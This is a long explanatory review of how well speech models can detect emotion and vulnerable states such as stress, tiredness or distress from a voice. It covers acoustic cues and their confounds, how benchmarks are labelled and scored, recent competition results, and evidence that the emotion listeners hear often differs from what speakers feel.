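# What speech models can infer about a speaker's vulnerable mental states

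## What does a voice carry, and how are claims to read it tested?

Software can estimate from a recording of someone's speech whether they are sad, tired, drunk, stressed, lying or depressed. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have worked on such systems for decades, and some are in commercial use. In *Survey on Biomarkers in Human Vocalizations*, Härmä, den Brinker and colleagues (2024) report that many call-centre systems already detect arousal, meaning how activated a caller is, and describe proposed uses in cars, in home care and in tracking whether a medicine works. The estimate can draw on the words and on prosody, which is how the speaker says them, including pitch, loudness, rhythm, pauses and voice quality.

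A vulnerable state is any condition that makes people less able to look after their own interests. Someone who is exhausted, panicking or deeply depressed, for example, may find it harder than usual to weigh an offer or refuse a request. Panic and exhaustion pass within minutes or hours, while depression can last for months or years. This difference matters for both harm and testing. To study exhaustion, a researcher can record the same person rested and then tired. There is often no recording of a depressed person from before the illness, so researchers usually compare depressed people with other people, whose voices differ for many reasons unrelated to mood.

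### How the body makes a voice

When a person speaks, air from the lungs reaches the larynx, or voice box, where two small folds of tissue can close off the airway. Pressure builds under the closed folds until it pushes them apart and some air escapes. The pressure between the folds then drops, and this drop and the folds' springiness pull them shut again. *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* traces the sound of the voice to the constant repetition of this cycle. The number of cycles per second, measured in hertz, is the fundamental frequency, which listeners perceive as pitch.

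The buzz from the larynx then passes through the vocal tract, which consists of the throat, mouth and nose. The tract strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Moving the tongue or lips changes which ones, so the same buzz comes out as a different vowel. In *Good vibrations*, a review of 108 studies of positive emotion in the voice, Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter (2020) stress that speakers can control the larynx and the vocal tract independently. This is why a person can say the same word at a high or low pitch.

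Stress affects the voice fairly directly. Under stress, the muscle that stretches the vocal folds tightens and the air pressure beneath them rises, according to *Voice Stress Analysis* (Van Puyvelde, Neyt and colleagues, 2018). Stretched folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch, and higher pressure makes the voice louder. The vagus nerve, which helps to slow the heart, also has branches that work the muscles of the larynx, but how much it contributes to the effect of stress on speech is not settled. Breathing also affects speech. People who talk while exercising hard say fewer syllables per breath and stop for air in the middle of phrases.

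Voice quality is what makes two voices sound different even when their pitch and loudness match, such as hoarseness, breathiness, creakiness or tension. No human voice repeats its cycle perfectly. Jitter measures how much the length of the cycle varies from one to the next, and shimmer measures how much its strength varies. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the noisy part, and a low value goes with a rough or whispery voice. Both stress and a cold can alter all of these measures.

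A voice also carries timing, meaning how fast a person talks, how long they pause and where. A disfluency is an interruption in speech, such as "um", a repeated word, a restart or a long pause. Disfluencies tend to appear when a speaker needs more time to plan the next words. Tiredness, a hard question, speaking a second language or trying to be exact can all cause this. People also say "um" on purpose, to keep others from cutting in. Practice tends to reduce disfluencies. *The prosody of cheering in sports events* (Żygis, Wesolek and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links charismatic public speaking with fewer disfluencies and shorter pauses.

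### One shift, many causes

Raised pitch is a good test of how much a listener can infer from a single cue. In one case that Van Puyvelde and colleagues review, a helicopter pilot's average pitch rose from 123.9 hertz during a routine check to 200.1 hertz in the emergency before a crash. Fear is the obvious explanation, and pitch rose similarly in other recordings of pilots in danger.

People also raise their pitch in noise, even when they are in no danger. Nusseck, Immerz and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal Behavior of Teachers Reading with Raised Voice in a Noisy Environment*, had 13 teachers read aloud, first to a silent audience and then to one that imitated chatter by repeating "rhubarb". The women's average pitch rose from 220.7 to 286.4 hertz and the men's from 142.5 to 185.4, about 30 per cent in both cases. Phoneticians call this involuntary change the Lombard effect. It makes it hard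 to set a pitch threshold for fear, because the men reading over the chatter came close to the pilot's emergency pitch, and the women were above it before the noise began.

Excitement has a similar effect. Żygis and colleagues asked 30 German speakers to watch a video of a race and cheer on a runner by name. Their voices were higher and louder, with a wider range of pitch, than when they said the same names neutrally. But they heard crowd noise through headphones as they cheered, so part of the rise may again be due to the Lombard effect.

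A speaker may also raise the pitch to ask a question. Italian has no special word order for yes/no questions. For the experiment in *Instantaneous neural processing of communicative functions conveyed by speech prosody*, one woman recorded sentences such as "they are eating the pasta" with either a falling or a rising final word. The experimenters spliced the same opening words into both versions, so only the pitch of the last word separated the statement from the question. Outside the laboratory, the cue is less consistent. *CLEESE*, a paper on software for altering recorded speech, cites an analysis of 216 questions in which the most common tone on the yes/no questions was a fall.

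Physical stress also affects people's voices in different ways. In another study reviewed by Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 51 people exercised on a stair-stepper. Pitch rose in 60.8 per cent of them, fell in 13.6 per cent and did not change in the rest. Lack of oxygen seems to lower pitch even in an emergency. One pilot's pitch fell just before a fatal crash, and the pitch of a volunteer who read the same words in a low-pressure chamber also fell.

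A rise in pitch means little without knowing what the person was saying, how noisy the room was, and the speaker's usual pitch, which comes from recordings called a personal baseline. Adding more cues helps, but less than one might expect. In *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) looked for a stable acoustic description of each emotion in research published between 1996 and 2021 and did not find one. They call the link between acoustics and emotional states "still unclear". In the 1996 study where their review begins, panic fear and elation both raised the pitch of the voice, and the short descriptions of the two differ mainly in how much the pitch fluctuates. *Detecting Lombard Speech Using Deep Learning Approach* lists emotion recognition among the tasks that software performs less accurately when speakers adapt to a noisy room.

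### Three kinds of system, and the transcript

The oldest approach uses acoustic features that researchers choose by hand. A program measures average pitch, variation in loudness, jitter and the length of pauses, among others, and a classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations go with which label. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues describe a standard set of 62 measurements, GeMAPS, and an extended version with 88, eGeMAPS. Free software called openSMILE computes them, so different laboratories can measure the same things. Researchers can see which features drove a result, such as long pauses. But most of these measurements summarise a whole phrase or sentence, and much of the information in prosody lies in how the pitch moves from moment to moment.

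Large speech encoders learn their own features instead of relying on a hand-made list. An encoder is a neural network that turns sound into long strings of numbers, and it learns to do this from a great deal of audio without emotion labels. Developers trained wav2vec 2.0 to fill in masked stretches of sound, and they trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, mainly to turn speech into text. A researcher then adds a small classifying layer and trains it on a few thousand labelled recordings. Encoders can use patterns that nobody thought to list, including unwanted ones that reveal the microphone or the speaker's identity. If the same people appear in both the training and test recordings, a system can score well on depression simply by recognising their voices.

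An audio language model joins an encoder of this sort to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A user can play it a recording and ask how the speaker sounds, and both the question and the answer are in ordinary language. The model needs no fixed list of emotions and no training for the particular task. This flexibility makes it harder to test, because an answer such as "she sounds worn out" may be based on her tone or on her mention of a night shift. Experiments are needed to determine how much, if at all, today's voice assistants use tone.

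Many voice products have used a speech recogniser to transcribe the words and a text model to process the transcript. Transcription discards pitch, loudness and voice quality, and often "um" and repeated words. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured this loss using single sentences from podcasts, each labelled with one of ten emotion categories. They trained one set of models on the audio and another on the transcripts, then calculated how far each source reduced uncertainty about the label. The audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text about emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, which word order already helps to show.

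Despite its large advantage over the transcript, the audio removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about emotion. The comparison also put text at a disadvantage, because each model saw a single sentence with nothing before it and the text models came from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019. Yadavalli and colleagues expect that seeing more of the conversation would help text a good deal and prosody much less. In a real call, where a person may say outright that they have not slept for two days, the transcript could well be the better source.

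### What counts as the right answer

To test any of these systems, researchers need recordings labeled with the speaker's mental state. They call these labels ground truth, but in most collections they are estimates, and what a good score means depends on where the labels come from.

Recordings of acted speech are labelled with the emotion the actor was told to portray, so a system that does well on them has learned how actors portray emotions such as sadness. Of the 108 studies that Kamiloğlu and colleagues reviewed, 84 used acted samples. Acting lets researchers record one speaker saying the same sentence in every emotion, with nothing else changed. But Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues warn that actors may fall back on stereotypes, and that acted recordings differ acoustically from spontaneous speech.

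Listeners' ratings make it possible to use spontaneous speech. Several people listen to each clip and either name the emotion they hear or rate it for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal, and the researchers take the majority or the average. The resulting label describes perceived emotion. A system trained on these labels can at best match a typical listener's judgement, including the mistakes. If a man hides his despair well, every rater may mark him as calm, and the system's answer of "calm" will be scored as correct.

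Felt emotion, by contrast, is what the speaker reports feeling at that moment. Self-reports are the best evidence we have of feelings, but people forget or play things down, and one person's "7 out of 10" may be another's "4".

Physiological measurement gets around some of this by recording heart rate or the electrical conductance of the skin, which people cannot easily fake. In one study that Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe, Czech researchers recorded speech and heart rate during an exam, then again a few days later as a baseline, and used heart rate to confirm that the exam had been stressful. These signals track arousal, so they cannot distinguish dread from delight, both of which raise the heart rate.

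The most reliable answers to test a model against are checked facts, such as a urine test for a drug, a blood alcohol reading, a log of how many hours a volunteer has been awake, or an experiment in which the researcher knows which statements are false. Even these may not establish exactly what a researcher wants to know. A urine test can show that a drug has been in someone's body, sometimes days earlier, but not that it was affecting them when they spoke.

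Härmä and colleagues argue that a voice reading usually stands in for some other measurement, and that three errors add up in the result: the other measurement may be unreliable, its link to the voice may be loose, and the recording may be poor. They grade each error as low, medium or high for some twenty conditions. They rate the error in the other measurement as low for a blood alcohol test, and as medium for self-reported sleepiness and for the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician scores the severity of depression after an interview. These grades are their own judgement, not measurements, but the ordering is sensible. A voice model trained on Hamilton scores learns to predict those scores, including whatever the scale gets wrong.

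A program that is 80 per cent accurate may be recognising an actor's performance, agreeing with strangers' impressions, or detecting a drug that a laboratory has confirmed. Only the last shows that it has found something true about the speaker that they might have preferred to keep private.

### Reading the scores

Suppose a company tests a program on 100 callers, 10 of them exhausted and 90 rested. A program that always answers "rested" is right 90 per cent of the time even though it cannot tell the two groups apart, so accuracy alone is a poor measure when the state is rare.

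Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the hit rates for each class. If the program correctly identifies 6 of the 10 exhausted callers and 72 of the 90 rested ones, its hit rates are 60 and 80 per cent, and its balanced accuracy is 70 per cent. The program that always answers "rested" has hit rates of 0 and 100 per cent, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. Speech researchers often call this measure unweighted average recall. With more than two classes, the score expected from guessing is lower, such as 25 per cent for four emotions.

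Macro-F1 also takes false alarms into account. For each class, F1 is twice the product of precision (the share of the program's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds), divided by their sum. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The program above flagged 24 callers as exhausted, 6 of them correctly, so its precision is 25 per cent, its recall is 60 per cent and its F1 is 0.35. For rested callers the F1 is 0.87. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.61, against 0.47 for a program that always answers "rested". The balanced accuracy of 70 per cent does not show that three-quarters of the flags were wrong, and the share of wrong flags grows as the state gets rarer.

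Many programs return a score and leave the user to choose the cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate positive from negative cases without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two exhausted callers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three rested callers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one exhausted and one rested caller. The exhausted caller scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

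Correlation suits answers on a scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. If four speakers rate their own tiredness at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a program gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3, the correlation is 0.6. Its square, 0.36, is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Constant errors don't affect correlation, so it would still be 0.6 if the program had scored every speaker one point higher. Emotion researchers therefore often prefer the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when there are such errors. Here it would fall from 0.6 to 0.43.

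## How well do models recognise the emotion that listeners hear?

Speech emotion recognition assigns an emotion label or score to a recording of speech. For ordinary speech, researchers nearly always test models against perceived emotion. The main English benchmark of this kind is MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast clips that a group at the University of Texas at Dallas built from 2015 to 2025.

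### From podcast to label

*The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of speech clips taken from 6,007 podcasts. Software cut the podcasts into single-speaker turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds and removed those with music or much background noise. Most of the millions of remaining clips were probably neutral. To find the emotional ones, the group ran existing emotion recognition models on them and picked the clips that scored highest for the emotions it wanted.

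At least five people then listened to each clip. Each rater chose one main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, or wrote in another. They also scored the clip from 1 to 7 for valence, arousal and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker sounds). Each clip's scores are the averages across raters, and its label is the emotion chosen most often. If five raters choose anger, anger, sadness, neutral and contempt, the label is anger, although three of the five chose something else.

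A clip has no label if no emotion came out ahead. This happened to 48,180 of the 267,905 clips, or 18 per cent, and the public competitions leave such clips out of the test. The scores therefore cover only speech that listeners could more or less agree about, while a program running on live calls would also have to handle the rest.

Getting careful ratings took years. The group first paid anonymous workers online. In 2021 it noticed that someone was taking new batches as soon as they appeared, which suggested bots. It also noticed that some batches came back with every clip marked "happy". It switched to student raters, tested and retrained them, and discarded 44,968 of the old ratings.

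Agreement among the raters rose as a result. Researchers measure it with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a kappa of 0.23 for an early release of MSP-Podcast. The finished collection has a kappa of 0.41, which Busso and colleagues consider high for natural speech labelled with eight emotion categories.

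### Why actors are easier

Most older benchmarks use actors. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak set sentences in six emotions, and in IEMOCAP, ten actors perform scripted and improvised dialogues. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 collections in 15 languages, 28 of them acted.

Systems can score far higher on acted speech than on ordinary speech. In *Audio System One Model*, Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026) ran one off-the-shelf classifier, emotion2vec+, on MSP-Podcast and on 21 other collections, many of them acted. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.667 on the 21 and was 0.235 on MSP-Podcast. The gap overstates the difference in difficulty, because the classifier's developers had trained it on a package that includes 17 of the 21, and some of the 21 have as few as three emotions to choose from. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.667 average would greatly overestimate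 how well the product handles ordinary speech.

Fixed sentences and stereotyped delivery help to make acted speech easier to classify. IEMOCAP, which includes improvised dialogues, is less clear-cut, and the 2022 study found that raters could not agree on a label for 25 per cent of its clips. Researchers often make the task easier by keeping only four emotions, which leaves 5,531 of about 10,000 clips in the version that Zhang and colleagues use. *Stimulus Modality Matters* points out that IEMOCAP's raters also had information that speech models lack, because they watched video and could see the speakers' faces.

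High scores on IEMOCAP are also hard to compare. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites a finding that about 81 per cent of papers using IEMOCAP report results that others cannot reproduce, mainly because the dataset has no standard split into training and test clips.

### Two competitions

Competitions avoid this problem by keeping the test labels secret. Goncalves, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Odyssey 2024*, report on the first of two competitions that used MSP-Podcast. Thirty-one teams entered the task of classifying speech as one of eight emotions. The best macro-F1 was 0.357, against 0.311 for the organisers' baseline, which was the speech encoder WavLM with a small classifier on top. No team beat the baseline in the task of predicting valence, arousal and dominance.

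The Interspeech conference hosted a larger challenge the next year. Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. The test had 3,200 clips, 400 for each emotion, so guessing would get one in eight right. Busso and colleagues later retrained the baseline on the finished collection and scored 0.356 on these clips. They put the gain at about 8 per cent, which implies that the original baseline scored roughly 0.33.

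*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which combined 14 models and reached a macro-F1 of 0.432. It labelled 43 per cent of the clips correctly. It had scored 0.472 on clips that the team set aside from its own data, and developers' internal tests do tend to overstate performance. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, by Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, describes a system that combined only three models and scored just above 0.41, higher than 95 per cent of the submissions.

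For the three scales, the organisers ranked teams by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). With ρ for the ordinary correlation between predictions and ratings, σ for the spread of each and μ for the mean of each, the formula is:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

The score drops if the predictions run too high on average or bunch too closely around the middle. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues won the challenge with an average of 0.608 across arousal (0.683), valence (0.642) and dominance (0.498), against 0.580 for the baseline (*Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, 2025). Another team, Tzeng, Su and colleagues, had the best valence score, 0.695 (*Lessons Learnt*, 2025).

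The CCC is never higher than the ordinary correlation, so the winning arousal predictions account for at least 47 per cent of the variation in the raters' averages. Models are much better at placing a voice on a scale from calm to excited than at naming the emotion, and the scale is enough for many uses, such as flagging agitated callers.

Category scores seem to have changed little since then. In October 2026, Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared systems on 3,113 clips from the finished collection. Their new model scored 0.383 from the audio alone. A rebuilt version of MEDUSA's main component, which also uses a transcript, scored 0.400, and the margins of error overlap. Neither score is directly comparable with 0.432, because the competition used different clips. The audio language models they tested were all fairly small, with at most about 9 billion parameters. The best of them scored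 0.311 without training for the task.

### Fear, contempt and quiet voices

An average over eight emotions hides large differences between them. Goncalves and colleagues found that the three best systems from 2024 all mistook many clips of fear, contempt and disgust for anger. The systems also had difficulty with surprise, which they mistook for a range of other emotions. The top system was best at recognising anger, happiness, neutral speech and sadness.

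The organisers suspect that the confused emotions sound alike. The systems also had few examples of fear to learn from, since the finished collection has only 1,943 clips labelled fear, compared with 58,684 labelled happiness. That shortage reflects how rarely listeners hear fear in ordinary speech. For one part of the collection, the group rated every usable clip from 117 podcasts instead of using emotion models to select them, and 116 of the 14,822 clips were labelled fear.

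Fear is a bad emotion to miss when the aim is to protect vulnerable people. A call centre relying on a system that misses it could treat a frightened caller as hostile.

Models have trouble rating voices that sound calm or weak. For the quarter of the 2024 test clips that raters judged calmest, the baseline's arousal predictions were typically off by about 1.5 points on the 7-point scale, compared with 0.8 for the middle half. For the quarter that sounded weakest, its dominance predictions were off by about 1.7 points. The best entries from other teams showed the same pattern. A flat, defeated voice would probably fall into both groups.

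On valence, the baseline did better with the most unpleasant quarter of clips than with the most pleasant. Tzeng and colleagues split another set of test clips into three bands by the raters' average valence. Their model's CCC was 0.449 in the middle band (3 to 5) but 0.055 in the lowest (below 3). Correlations shrink when ratings are close together, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a score that close to zero means the model could barely rank the unhappy-sounding clips by severity, which is what someone looking for a person in crisis would want to know.

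### Words and tone

Nearly all the leading entries used the words as well as the sound. Of MEDUSA's 14 models, 12 included a text model that worked on an automatic transcript. The words help mostly with judging valence. Tzeng and colleagues explain that valence depends more on what a person says, while arousal and dominance depend more on how they say it. Someone who says "I lost my job today" in a level voice sounds calm, and a listener can tell only from the words that the news is bad.

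Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained the same system with and without text. Adding text raised the valence score most, from 0.700 to 0.733 on their validation clips, while arousal rose from 0.653 to 0.669 and dominance from 0.565 to 0.574. For the eight categories, Feng and colleagues raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402 by adding text to their better audio model.

Those small gains don't establish that models recognise emotion almost entirely from tone, because an audio model has access to the words too. The better of Feng and colleagues' two audio models was built on Whisper, whose encoder learned to transcribe speech and so keeps much of the sentence in its features. Words alone are also quite informative. Tzeng and colleagues' text model scored 0.260 using only the transcripts, on clips where the audio baseline scored 0.330.

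A cleaner test of tone uses sentences whose words don't reveal the emotion. Bellver-Soler and colleagues found 17 collections, mostly acted, in which a system with only the transcript did no better than chance. Their model still averaged 0.419 on these collections, well above the roughly 0.17 expected from guessing. Tone alone clearly conveys emotion in acted speech, but how much it conveys in a podcast or phone call is much less certain.

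### Are the labels to blame?

One defence of these scores is that the labels are partly arbitrary. If two of five raters heard anger and the other three each heard a different emotion from everyone else, a system that answers "sadness" is marked wrong, though its answer may be reasonable. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measured how common such clips are, using a scale that runs from 0 when all raters choose the same emotion to 1 when their votes spread evenly over every category. With nine categories, the split in this example comes to 0.61. Between 20 and 34 per cent of clips scored above 0.6, depending on the part of the collection.

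Systems recognise emotion better when they learn from all the listeners' votes, so that a clip with three votes for anger and two for sadness counts as 60 per cent angry and 40 per cent sad. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues replaced the vote shares with single labels, macro-F1 fell by 8 per cent on average, more than for any other change they tried. Vote shares also let developers use clips without an agreed label. These made up about 19 per cent of the competition's training data, and most earlier studies had discarded such clips.

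Another sensible way to score a system is by how much probability it gives to the answers that listeners chose, as Bellver-Soler and colleagues did. A baseline that always gives each emotion its overall share of the votes put about 16 per cent on a typical vote (as a geometric mean). Bellver-Soler and colleagues' model put about 22 per cent, so it had learned a little about how listeners' answers vary. The audio language models with no training for the task did worse than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that such models' answers line up with the spread of human opinion. They pooled each model's answers to five prompts, which may explain some of the difference.

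Agreement among the raters suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain all of the models' errors. On the competition's test clips, kappa was 0.51. With eight equally common emotions, this means that two raters chose the same emotion about 57 per cent of the time. Matching the group's most common choice is easier than matching one other person's, yet MEDUSA did so only 43 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the raters, since the test included only clips on which they had agreed on a label. Even so, systems could still improve before reaching the level of a single careful listener.

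*Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) replicated many earlier models on MSP-Podcast and a collection of spontaneous German speech. On the German clips, it compared disagreement among the human raters with disagreement among the models. If ambiguous speech were the main obstacle, people and models should struggle with the same clips. But the rank correlation between the two kinds of disagreement was only 0.33 with two categories and 0.20 with five, so much of the speech that confuses the models is clear enough to people.

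Labels can also inflate a model's score. A rating may depend on the clip the rater heard just before, an effect called priming. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models trained on sentences with ratings biased in this way performed best. Some of a good score may therefore come from reproducing a bias that the raters share.

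### Away from the benchmark

Even within MSP-Podcast, the result depends heavily on how the group chose the test clips. These are the figures of Busso and colleagues for the same WavLM baseline on the three test sets:

| Test set | Choice of clips | Neutral clips | Kappa among raters | Macro-F1 | CCC for valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Emotion models picked likely candidates | 27% | 0.41 | 0.297 | 0.722 |
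| Test 2 | Every usable clip from 117 podcasts | 46% | 0.29 | 0.206 | 0.549 |
| Test 3 | 400 clips for each emotion | 12.5% | 0.51 | 0.356 | 0.632 |

The competitions used Test 3 or an earlier version of it. Test 2 is the closest to what a deployed system would encounter, because its speech was not selected for emotion, and it has the lowest scores in every column. Raters also agreed least on Test 2, so some of the drop comes from the labels. Most emotions are also rare in it, which lowers precision.

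In *Switchboard-Affect*, Romana, Narain and colleagues call podcast speech "pseudo-acted" because people who know they have an audience may exaggerate or adjust what they express. They therefore collected emotion labels for Switchboard, a set of recorded conversations, to test existing models on people who are just talking to each other.

Models trained on one kind of speech don't easily recognise emotion in another. Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained their model on MSP-Podcast and two smaller collections of acted speech, CREMA-D and an Italian one. When they left out the two acted collections, the model's average score on 21 unfamiliar collections fell from 0.440 to 0.362, even though MSP-Podcast is by far the largest of the three. The 21 collections cover 13 languages, but they also differ in acting style and recording conditions, so the test does not isolate the effect of a new language.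 For the two audio language models that Zhang and colleagues tried, macro-F1 was below 0.20 on eight of the 35 collections even with the best available prompt.

The scores above also don't measure how well models handle noisy recordings, because the Dallas group discarded clips with more than a modest level of background sound.

The competitions also rank teams by one score across all speakers, which would not show whether a system did well on some groups and badly on others. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the data they received came from 26 per cent of the speakers. The raters were an even narrower group. The 75 students who replaced the online workers supplied 66 per cent of the ratings in the finished collection, so a system that labels a clip "correctly" has usually matched the judgement of students at one university in Texas.

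## Does the emotion heard match the emotion felt?

Even a system that always agreed with the Texas raters could be wrong about the speakers, since nobody asked the people on the podcasts how they felt. A speaker may show a feeling, hide it or put on a different one. Whatever they show becomes cues that a microphone can pick up, such as loudness or word choice, though noise blurs some of them. A listener then forms an impression from those cues, and the label records that impression. Timo Koch argues in his 2023 dissertation, *Affect experience in natural language collected with smartphones*, that commercial products trained on actors or on raters' labels have therefore mostly learned about expression, although their buyers want to know about feeling.

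Acted speech has the same problem. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) examines an Italian collection that labels every clip with both the emotion the speaker had to portray and the judgements of five listeners, but neither label records what the speaker felt.

### Asking people as they go

Psychologists get closer to felt emotion with experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people several times a day, for a week or more, to rate their current mood. In voice studies, the phone or a small recorder also captures speech at about the same time. For example, Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues collected mood ratings and voice recordings ten times a day for two weeks for *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (2022). Researchers then train a model on some of the participants and check whether its scores track the others' ratings.

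Speakers' own reports of their emotions can test a system in ways that listeners' labels cannot. A system that judges a despairing man to be calm gets a lower score, even if every listener would have made the same mistake. Because each person reports many times, researchers can also test whether a system detects that someone feels worse than usual, which is a different skill from detecting that one person is gloomier than another. The recordings come from ordinary days, including uneventful moments.

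El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained WavLM, the encoder behind the competition baseline, on the podcast listeners' ratings and tested it on MuSE, a collection of 273 monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers in MuSE rated their own valence and arousal right after talking, and outside listeners also rated the recordings. The model's arousal predictions had a concordance correlation of 0.48 with the listeners' ratings and 0.03 with the speakers' own. For valence, the correlations were 0.42 with the listeners' ratings and 0.26 with the speakers' own.

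Listeners matched speakers' own arousal ratings no better than the model did, so a better model would not have closed the gap. The concordance between listeners' and speakers' ratings was −0.04 for arousal, compared with 0.30 for valence. Arousal is the scale that models trained on listeners' labels predict best from sound, yet here it was the one on which listeners and speakers did not agree. Perhaps people who feel keyed up can still talk evenly, or perhaps speakers and listeners mean different things by "activated."

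Speakers and listeners agreed much better on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues, with concordances of 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. But those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so their self-reports were partly ratings of perceived emotion. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of these self-reports probably explains the difference.

### Tone on an ordinary day

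*(Not) Hearing Happiness* (Weidman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is the largest test of whether tone reveals felt emotion. Across three studies, 20,197 participants repeatedly reported how happy they felt and supplied audio of their speech and the sounds around them. Three kinds of machine learning model, tested with two sets of acoustic features, predicted happy mood barely better than chance. Human coders provided no further insight into people's mood.

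Recordings like these mix tone with topic, so a model might detect what people were doing instead of how they sounded. Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, removed the topic by giving people sentences to read. Each evening during two two-week periods in 2020, an app asked German adults to rate their valence and arousal from 1 to 6 and then read nine short sentences aloud. Three were positive ("My team won yesterday"), three negative ("Nobody is interested in my life") and three neutral. The phone calculated the 88 eGeMAPS measurements, sent them to the researchers and deleted the recording.

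The team kept 9,877 recordings from 560 people. It trained models to predict arousal and valence from 88 measurements of each recording, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. The correlation between predicted and reported arousal was 0.12, so the predictions accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variation in people's reports. For valence, the correlation was 0.02. Using 6,373 measurements instead raised the correlations only to 0.13 for arousal and 0.03 for valence. With the original 88 measurements, a model distinguished men from women with a balanced accuracy of about 92 per cent.

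### Why the speaker's sex is so much easier

Sex affects the size of the larynx and vocal tract, so it strongly affects every recording a person makes. In the classroom experiment on noise, the women's average pitch was about 55 per cent higher than the men's when both read to a silent audience. In the German study, which collected about 18 recordings per person on average, the sex label was also the same for all of a person's recordings, while their mood could change from one evening to the next.

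Differences between speakers can also mask passing states. In the German recordings, those differences accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the harmonics-to-noise ratio and 67 per cent in loudness. A loud recording therefore usually came from a loud person or someone who always held the phone close.

One woman might normally speak at 60 decibels and reach 64 when agitated, while another speaks at 70 when calm. Given one recording of each woman in those states, a model that has learned to associate loudness with arousal will rank the calm woman as more agitated. With a personal baseline, it could detect that the first woman was 4 decibels above her usual level. Without one, it can more easily infer who a speaker is than how they feel at the time.

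The contrast with sex is less useful as a check on recording quality, because sex affects the voice so strongly that a model could detect it even in poor recordings, where faint traces of mood might be lost. Age is a better check because it affects the voice less. Koch, analysing almost the same recordings in his dissertation, predicted the speakers' age with a correlation of 0.39. The recordings therefore preserved some fairly subtle information about the speakers, even though the models for valence and arousal were not significantly better than chance.

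He also had the models predict how far each mood report departed from the speaker's median, and the correlation for arousal was still only 0.12. This only partly tested personal baselines, since he seems to have adjusted the mood reports for each speaker but not the voice measurements.

### What the words give away

People can also reveal a feeling by what they talk about. Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, looked for this in unprompted conversation. Students at Washington University in St. Louis wore a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every nine and a half minutes between 7 a.m. and 2 a.m. Four times a day they rated the positive and negative emotion they had felt during a particular hour. Assistants transcribed the students' speech, and a program called LIWC counted the words on its lists of positive and negative emotion words.

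Among the 185 students with enough data, counts of emotion words did not track felt emotion. One reason is that word lists ignore context, so "great" counts as positive even in "a great disaster". Another is that people rarely mention their feelings when they talk about food, classes and plans, which make up much of everyday talk. How much the students talked was more informative than their emotion words. They talked more in hours when they felt better, with a standardised coefficient of 0.20 (interpreted much like a correlation).

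Listeners judged emotion better than the word lists did. Up to six assistants per student listened to about three minutes of sound from each rated hour and judged how the student felt. Their ratings followed the student's own ups and downs with a coefficient of 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of the human coders in Weidman and colleagues' paper, which used these same recordings in one of its three studies. Averaging ratings from several listeners may have helped. Sun and colleagues started with three per student and added three more because the first averages were too unreliable.

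The same listeners were poor at comparing students with each other. The correlation between their average ratings and the students' average reports was 0.13 for positive emotion and a statistically nonsignificant 0.11 for negative emotion. Each assistant had listened to many hours from the same student and so had something like a personal baseline, which may be why they judged changes within a student better than differences between students. Negative emotion was harder to hear than positive emotion in both comparisons, which is a problem for anyone trying to detect distress.

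### Free speech and newer encoders

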